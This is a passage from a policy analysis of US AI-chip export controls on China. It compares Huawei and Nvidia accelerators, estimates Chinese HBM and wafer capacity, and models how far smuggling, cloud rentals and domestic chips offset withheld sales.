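The main Chinese supplier after that is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory. To make HBM, it has to stack eight or more memory dies without cracking, warping or overheating them. Wang, Xie and Dylan Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study, estimate that about 35% of the dies survive the first stage and 70% of the output survives stacking, so only about a quarter is usable. They expect CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025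 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide and earns the company higher margins, and a wafer holds more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's share sale doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push the company to make more HBM anyway. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

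To cope with the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less data movement. The 950DT has HBM and is meant for writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Even so, the shortage has pushed the price of a 950DT above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to a Reuters report cited by the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000. At the higher price, the 950DT provides about a sixth as much 4-bit calculation per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000.

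Some foreign HBM still reaches China. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries that ship partly assembled modules, which the rules don't treat as finished chips. Chinese companies then remove the memory and put it on their own accelerators.

### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

This table compares the chips by total processing performance, the measure that American regulators use. The Huawei figures are taken or calculated from Epoch AI's, the H200's score is from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), and the rest are based on Nvidia's specifications.

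| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |

Huang's remark that the Chinese "use twice as many" is about right for replacing H200s. It takes nearly seven Ascend 950s to match a B300's computing power but only two 950DTs to match its memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is writing text.

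The chips also have to work together. Nvidia links 72 in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei's CloudMatrix system does the same for 384 chips, though each link is slower. Epoch AI thinks large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate at full speed. They are grouped into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data going between distant chips shares links that may be congested. For some kinds of model, engineers can keep most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

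To match a cluster of 100,000 B300s, a Chinese company using 950DTs would need 675,000 chips for the same 4-bit speed, or 200,000 for the same bandwidth.

- **Power:** Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the B300's power at 2.2 to 3.1 times that of leading server processors, or roughly 1,100 watts. I have no need of precision for the Ascend, so assume 600.
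- **Wafers:** A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. With D at 0.26, about 35% of them work, which leaves 50. Each chip needs two, and if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, one wafer produces about 20 finished Ascends.
- **Memory:** Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026.

| | 100,000 B300s | Ascends to match speed | Ascends to match bandwidth |
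|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 675,000 | 200,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 110 MW | 405 MW | 120 MW |
| SMIC wafers | none | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| Chinese HBM at the 2026 rate | none | 2.8 years' supply | 10 months' supply |

Huang's argument is right about energy in this case. An ordinary power station could supply the extra 300 megawatts, and 33,000 wafers is little more than half a month of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026. But the company would also need nearly three years of the country's HBM, and extra electricity can't replace that memory. At a larger scale, there wouldn't be enough processors either. Matching Nvidia's entire 2026 output would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, or three years of all SMIC's advanced production.

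The ratio depends on which chips are compared and at what numerical precision. RAND estimated in 2025 that 300,000 Ascend 910Cs might match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. This ratio is lower probably because the 910C is faster than the 950 and Nvidia's advantage is largest with 4-bit numbers. In practice, a Chinese company would need more chips than these figures suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

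### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI estimates the number of Huawei chips from the memory available from each source: 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Weighted by speed, these chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s.

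McGuire started instead from the highest public reports of Huawei's production and assumed continued growth. His median case was 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his aggressive case doubled every figure. In 2026, Huawei's chips would provide less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia's in the median case and about 4% to 5% as much in the aggressive one. Both percentages would fall in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips and making more of them. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but his conclusion doesn't depend on low estimates of Huawei's production.

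Other Chinese companies add a little to Huawei's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's total.

Five per cent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. McGuire says the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. If Chinese companies pooled Huawei's 2026 chips, they would on paper provide as much compute as three data centres of that size. This supports Huang's view that China can train a powerful model, though it would have far less compute left to run one widely.

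### When the gap might close

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a four-year lag means a sevenfold difference in speed. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package.

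Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack processor dies. China has decades of experience in packaging, and Huawei already mass-produces a stacked phone chip, the Kirin 9050, with 53.5% more transistors in the same area, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. AI accelerators are much harder to stack because they run hotter and their larger dies are more likely to have defects, and one bad die ruins the pair. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but only 1% or 2% of stacks made from the largest dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to release a stacked version of its Ascend accelerator until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies in 2028.

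China's output of AI chips could grow faster than their quality improves. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 if Chinese memory makers expand very quickly. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what it makes in 2026. The forecast would leave a large gap between China and America, which matters if the concern is their relative position. If the concern is China reaching a particular amount of compute, the forecast implies a delay of about four years.

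Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42% in 2025 to 70% by 2030. This measures how much of its own demand China can meet, and a country can become self-sufficient while remaining far behind.

### China's EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, using some components from older ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

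The machine had still not made a working chip by October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. That autumn a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, compared with the roughly 500 that commercial machines need. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures what remains after collecting and focusing it, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out.

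ASML's history suggests a long wait. It shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them in 2019. If China also needs 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it will begin commercial production in 2038. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's record in a similar way and arrives at the late 2030s. Chinese engineers could be quicker, since they know which approach worked and have generous state funding, but they also have to replace much of ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers.

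China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines, which would let SMIC print more 7-nanometre chips. A state-owned company, Aishengna, began producing them in July 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the investment bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years and thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade. Low and colleagues, who published a month before the news of Aishengna's production, put large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. The news makes UBS's shorter timeline look more plausible, though five machines are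 far from large-scale use.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some predictions that China would catch up quickly have not come true so far. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. A year later, Huawei's newest accelerator had half the speed of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. CSIS suggested in 2025 that Chinese research on carbon nanotubes and other new materials might leapfrog existing technology. That could still happen, but Huawei's plans for the next five years rely on stacking ordinary silicon.

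Predictions that China would fail have been no more accurate. ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that, according to Reuters, the Shenzhen team had already reached. Huawei planned in 2025 to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips implies about three million dies. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until late 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the first version of that chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

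The US Commerce Department's forecast is harder to judge. In June 2025 the department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone produced 800,000. But many of those contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. SemiAnalysis counted 2.9 million Ascend dies made at TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The department greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei would have, but its forecast may have been close to the number China could make by itself.

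Forecasters have tended to underestimate what Chinese engineers could prototype or build with foreign parts, while those optimistic about China's progress have overestimated how soon it could mass-produce the same technology on its own. The Shenzhen prototype is therefore good evidence that China can eventually build an EUV machine, but weak evidence that it will have hundreds of them by 2030.

### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

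Most forecasts of Chinese output also depend on what foreign companies keep selling to China. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, Low and colleagues report. Aishengna's five machines are few by comparison. Some Chinese factories can still buy an immersion model from ASML, though the MATCH Act would stop those sales. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China and expects demand there to continue into 2027 and beyond, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

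The machines need spare parts and servicing, which Western governments could also restrict. Even LogicFolding relies on foreign equipment, though export controls don't cover most of the tools needed to stack two layers. Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond one die to another, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

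Morgan Stanley's 70% forecast assumes that China will build new advanced factories before 2030. Those factories will need imported lithography machines unless Chinese toolmakers expand much faster than planned. If Washington and its allies stopped selling and servicing the machines, the forecast date would probably be later, and if they relaxed the rules, it would be earlier. ChinaTalk complained in April 2026 that the Trump administration had done almost nothing about the machines while the debate focused on chips.

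Forecasts can include chip sales in the same way. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, the country would have gained more compute than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Anyone who predicts that China will soon have plenty of compute therefore has to say whether they are counting imported chips. If they are, the prediction can't show that selling chips to China makes no difference.

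## What replaces a chip that is not sold

If the United States refuses to sell China 100,000 accelerators, the customers who wanted them will look for substitutes. They may order from Huawei, buy smuggled Nvidia chips, rent computers in another country, or import a weaker chip that needs no licence. The refusal is futile only if these substitutes replace nearly all the computing power withheld.

### Counting the chips a sale displaces

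Domestic chips are the substitute people usually have in mind. Let p be the performance of one imported chip and q the performance of one domestic chip. Let d be the displacement rate, the number of domestic chips that go unmade or unsold for each chip imported. Each sale then adds this much to China's compute:

p − d × q

Suppose an American company sells 100,000 chips with p = 1, and the domestic alternative has q = 0.4.

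| Displacement rate (d) | Compute imported | Domestic compute lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Even if every imported chip displaces a domestic one, China keeps 60% of the compute it would gain with no displacement, because the imported chip performs 2.5 times as well (p/q = 2.5). The sale makes no difference to China's compute only when each import displaces 2.5 domestic chips (d = p/q). Above that, selling would reduce China's compute.

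The displacement rate, d, depends on how many Huawei chips a customer would need in place of one Nvidia chip and on whether Huawei has them to sell. Huang was describing the first when he told Patel that the Chinese "use twice as many" chips, to explain why Huawei would replace whatever Nvidia didn't ship. If a Huawei chip is half as good, and Huawei can supply two for each Nvidia chip not sold, then d would be 2 and the Nvidia sale would add nothing.

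Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million chips a year and Chinese customers want 3 million. Alibaba gets permission to buy 100,000 Nvidia chips and cancels an order for 200,000 of Huawei's. Huawei sells those 200,000 to the next customer in the queue, its factories make as many chips as before, and d is zero. If customers wanted only 1.2 million chips, nobody would be waiting for those 200,000, so Huawei would store them or not make them, and d would be 2.

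Imports could displace a small number of Chinese accelerators even in a shortage. Huawei's phones and accelerators compete for the same advanced production lines, and Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has admitted that China can't make enough chips for both, according to the Chinese business article *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei's AI chips are selling out"; Huxiu, 2026). If imports pushed down the price of accelerators, Huawei might use more of its wafers for phones.

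A sale also can't displace more chips than China would have made. In March, the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new licensing rule could allow Nvidia and AMD to export up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates that China's own 2026 production will equal about 1.1 million H100s. For a million H200s to add nothing to China's compute, Chinese chipmakers would have to lose about nine-tenths of their output for the year. The institute has a lower estimate of Chinese production and says the exports would provide about four times as much compute as China could make. If that's right, the sale would add compute even if Chinese chipmakers produced nothing that year.

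Here d includes only chips that existing factories would otherwise have made and sold. It excludes any longer-term effect on investment, such as Chinese companies building fewer factories because they expect American competition.

### Signs of a shortage

The clearest evidence that d is currently low comes from Huawei. In September 2026, a journalist asked how the company would encourage Chinese developers to train models on its chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, replied that sales would depend on supply rather than on "how hard we are going to push model providers", according to the company's summary of the meeting (Huawei, 2026). He said Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China and so had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Huawei has some reason to boast about demand, but less reason to tell customers that it can't serve them.

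At the same meeting, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, predicted that China would soon have six or seven laboratories training very large models. He thought they would need clusters about as large as the 256,000-chip system Huawei was testing. Six such clusters would use about 1.5 million chips, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

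Chinese AI chip prices have risen too. A September 2026 Reuters report in Mint, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, says that Huawei was quoting 20% to 50% more for the 950DT than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Even the price of the older Ascend 910C had risen, from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

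The price rises are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because the chipmakers were also paying more for memory. Stronger evidence comes from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, which doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and sent it processors set aside for internal use. Iluvatar wouldn't have needed to send those processors if it had unsold chips.

Chinese companies have also ordered more than six million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that are much less powerful than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of them, at about $11,400 each, according to another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia has reportedly said it can make at most three million worldwide in 2027.

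The figure of six million probably overstates demand, because customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order more than they need. But even if true demand were only a tenth of the orders, it would still exceed the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of the year.

The orders also suggest that the shortage has become worse. In September 2025 Nvidia launched a similar card for China, the RTX 6000D. Some large companies didn't order any, according to Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek news report. They thought it was expensive for what it did and still hoped that better chips would be allowed. A year later they were competing for a card with about the same performance.

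### What the shipment figures can show

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Reuters). Xu had said Huawei was already ahead of Nvidia by its own data, but he gave no figures.

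IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, while everyone else shipped over 600,000 more. This could mean that Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's at a displacement rate above 1, though that may not be what happened.

But d compares two versions of the same six months, one with more Nvidia chips and one with fewer. Huawei was expanding production anyway. If Huawei would have sold every chip it could make in either version, Nvidia's retreat gave it a larger share of the market without giving China any more Huawei chips. The totals also count weak and strong chips equally, and IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones.

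Some Chinese chipmakers may not be in Huawei's position. Two of the eleven that IDC tracks did not increase their shipments, even though the largest companies were desperate for chips. Those two may have been short of parts, or their products may have been too hard to use. If they lacked buyers, imported chips could displace some of their sales.

The Institute for Progress concludes that American sales would add to China's compute because Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, and it expects Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips through procurement rules. Such rules also keep d low, because a company that has to buy a certain number of Huawei chips will buy them even if it can get Nvidia's. Beijing can also delay imports, which add nothing to the mainland's compute until they arrive. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval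 in early November, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

Displacement will probably rise if Chinese companies solve their memory shortage. A sale that adds almost its full value in 2026 might add much less in 2029, when Huawei could have spare chips and be looking for customers. An estimate of d therefore goes out of date quickly, and a policy based on it needs regular review.

### Developers who are short of compute

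Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly described shortages of compute, according to Feith's analysis, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Users of Chinese models have noticed too. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

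The same article suggests that the shortage helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If Moonshot can't serve all its users, other companies can run its model for them, some on American hardware. This lets a Chinese model spread without using much of China's compute, so its popularity abroad is weak evidence of how many chips its developer has.

Chinese executives may exaggerate the shortage, because they want Washington to allow exports and Beijing to allow imports, and complaining could help with both. But a start-up that tells the public its product is slow risks losing customers, and the companies' spending supports their complaints. They pay extra for smuggled chips and sign rental contracts for years ahead.

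### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they counted the chips that court cases and press investigations alleged had left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Some of those allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, but most smuggling presumably goes undetected. After adjusting for overcounting and undetected smuggling, they got a median of about 530,000. Second, they estimated the resale market inside China from the number of sellers and how much each one sold, and got about 700,000.

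The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. The researchers assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips. Epoch AI compares its result with an earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents, which also has a very wide range. A later study of trade records, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

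Nvidia long denied that its best chips were being smuggled into China. In December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that premium, a buyer with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips. This isn't true of every product. In 2025, a banned Nvidia gaming card sold on the grey market for less than half the price of the legal RTX 6000D, and performed better.

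Small lot sizes are another difficulty. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found that sellers who stated their stock offered an average of about 1,200 processors in server listings and 400 in listings for separate cards. Larger deals happen, but a developer that wants 100,000 identical chips in one building would have trouble assembling them from lots this small. It also can't expect Nvidia to repair them, and its supply could be cut off if the seller is arrested.

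Some buyers pay up to double for banned chips, which casts doubt on Huang's claim that Huawei can fill the gap. Few would pay that much if they could get enough Ascend chips to do the same work at a reasonable price.

### Rented computers

Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 to rent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. These arrangements were legal when Carnegie published the study in May.

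Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, puts the possible range between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the government either. Even the lower number is as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled compute.

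Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip, about twice what a newer B300 costs to buy, though the rent presumably also covers buildings, power and networking. Renting is quick because the customer doesn't have to build a data centre, but someone else can cut off access to the chips. Exame reports that Oracle, under pressure from the Trump administration, cancelled a deal worth about $7 billion that would have given Tencent access to some 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia.

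In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind, which Moonshot depends on heavily. Moonshot normally goes about six months between major releases, but expects to need twelve months or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source said that the capacity available in China couldn't replace it. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

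This comes close to a direct test of substitution. If Huawei could replace each Nvidia chip with one or even two of its own, Moonshot could move its training to China. Moonshot's expectations suggest that Huawei can't, at least not soon. But they come from one anonymous source and describe a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Better defences against distillation have also slowed Moonshot and helped delay Zhipu's next flagship, so any late release will have more than one cause.

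Some Chinese developers may cope better than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that the data centres that used to serve Chinese customers now have excess capacity.

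### Weaker chips that remain legal

The H20, introduced in 2024, is the best known of the weaker chips that Nvidia has designed for China. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, and that together they had the computing speed of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to more than $80,000 per H100 equivalent. The H20's fast memory made it better value for running models than this figure suggests, but it was expensive for training them.

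The RTX PRO 5500 has similar limitations. Its buyers mostly want it for inference, and unlike the H200, it isn't designed to be linked in large numbers. It could still free better chips for training by taking over some of the work of answering users.

Nvidia may also take a long time to deliver the chip, which, like Huawei's chips, is a useful substitute only for customers who can get it. Stockton, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* that Chinese customers will receive only tens of thousands in the next few months, or about 1% of what they ordered. They expect 700,000 by the end of 2027.

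### What a leaky control achieves

If Washington withholds n chips of performance p, and substitutes replace a share s of that compute, the control reduces China's compute by

n × p × (1 − s)

Suppose a control withholds 100,000 chips with p = 1. Chinese companies then smuggle in 25,000 units of compute, rent 20,000 and buy 15,000 as weaker legal chips. In this case s is 0.6, and China is still 40,000 units short. The control has lost more than half its benefit and might no longer be worth its cost, but it would be futile only if s were 1.

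Leakage also reduces the cost to American companies. Nvidia originally sold most of the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent, so it lost less business than the official figures for China indicate.

s is a share of the compute that the controls would otherwise have denied China, though people sometimes confuse it with the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate that a third of China's compute was smuggled is a share of the compute China has. Suppose a country has 3 units of compute, 1 of them smuggled. If it would have had 9 units without the controls, smuggling has replaced 1 of the 7 units they would otherwise have denied it, or a seventh. If it would have had only 3.5 units, smuggling has replaced 1 of 1.5 units, or two-thirds.

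Nobody can observe how much China would have bought without the controls, but its share of AI compute provides some evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. The median smuggling estimate would add about 3 percentage points, bringing the share to about 8%, which is still small for a country that Huang describes as the world's second-largest computing market. Higher American spending is part of the reason, but the controls probably are too.

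Substitutes also affect how much compute a legal sale adds, because a company that can buy H200s openly may smuggle fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. If buyers smuggled one fewer B200 for every ten H200s sold legally, the sale would add the compute of about 7.5 H100s instead of 10. This is a reasonable argument for selling some chips, but in a severe shortage many buyers will want both legal and smuggled chips.

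Restricting one source of chips can increase the use of another. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, partly because the restrictions on the H20 had made smuggling more profitable. Something similar may now be happening with rentals. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has stepped up its search for computers to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If it finds enough of either to release Kimi K4 on time, s is higher than Moonshot's staff believe.

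## Whether restrictions speed up China's own chip industry

Withholding American chips could leave China with more compute in the long run if it led Chinese companies to design better chips and build more factories than they otherwise would. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue from economic history that performance gaps created by export controls are unlikely to last. But a control backfires only if China catches up sooner than it would have without the control.

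### How a ban could help or hurt Chinese chipmakers

Before the controls, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a domestic accelerator that was slower than Nvidia's and harder to program. If the company can't get Nvidia's chips, it may buy the domestic one, which gives the chipmaker more revenue to spend on research and more users to find faults in its chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, but the engineers presumably learned what to fix. Programmers who would have written code for CUDA write it for Huawei's software instead, which makes Huawei's chips easier for the next customer to use.

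CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls are inadvertently making China's push for self-reliance more urgent and more unified. It describes massive public investment, government purchasing rules that favour domestic products, and a growing fear of losing foreign suppliers. Even companies that can still buy American chips have a reason to support a domestic supplier now if they expect another ban.

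Restrictions also hurt China's chip industry. Without EUV machines, SMIC pays more to make its best chips and has to throw more of them away. Engineers in Shenzhen have spent years re-creating a machine that ASML already sells, when they could have worked on something new. Chinese companies also lose contact with foreign engineers who know how to solve their problems.

Much of the help that restrictions give China's chip industry comes from controls on chips, and much of the damage comes from controls on chipmaking machines. The machine controls could also backfire, because a Chinese toolmaker such as Aishengna would struggle to sell lithography machines if SMIC could buy everything it wanted from ASML. But developing a lithography machine takes much longer than switching to another supplier's chips.

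Extra customers wouldn't raise Huawei's output immediately, because the company already has more orders than it can fill. They could raise output later if Huawei and its suppliers spent the money on new production lines.

### China's chip programmes before 2022

Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. In 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of the country's core components and basic materials by 2025. It created a second chip fund with about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third fund with 344 billion yuan in 2024.

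China's third national chip fund, the only one created after the October 2022 controls, was about as large as the first two together. But the second was about 50% larger than the first, so Beijing would probably have increased its spending even without those controls. The second fund, created in 2019, may also have been partly a response to American restrictions, since Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List earlier that year and had blocked sales of some supercomputer chips to China in 2015. This makes it hard to find a recent period without controls for comparison.

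Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the US added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang (2025), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. Average growth over that period was about 12% a year, down from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that sanctions led Huawei to invest more. It might have spent even more without them, or its spending growth might have slowed for unrelated reasons.

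People also disagree about what to conclude from Huawei's 2023 phone, which had a processor made with SMIC's 7-nanometre process. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* reports that Beijing cited Huawei's new phones as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, while American experts and officials took them as evidence that the controls were working. Both sides had a point, because Huawei had gone backwards from the more advanced 5-nanometre TSMC chip in its 2020 phone, while SMIC had gained a large customer. SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometre chip, for bitcoin mining, before October 2022.

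A longer record can show whether a trend began before the controls, but not what the trend would have been without them. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.7 million Chinese patents to the scientific papers their ideas probably came from, and measures how much of that science came from the United States, China and other countries over time.

### Comparing restricted firms with unrestricted ones

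Economists try to isolate the effect of restrictions by comparing firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that didn't. Suppose restricted firms go from 10 patents a year to 16, while unrestricted firms go from 10 to 14. The estimated effect of the restriction is 2 patents a year, because the restricted firms would presumably have gained the other 4 anyway.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace. It also subtracts any effect that the two groups share. If controls on a few companies frighten all of Chinese industry into buying domestic chips, both groups may invent more, and the estimate will leave out much of the backfire. If Beijing instead moves subsidies from unrestricted firms to restricted ones, a transfer between companies will appear as a national gain.

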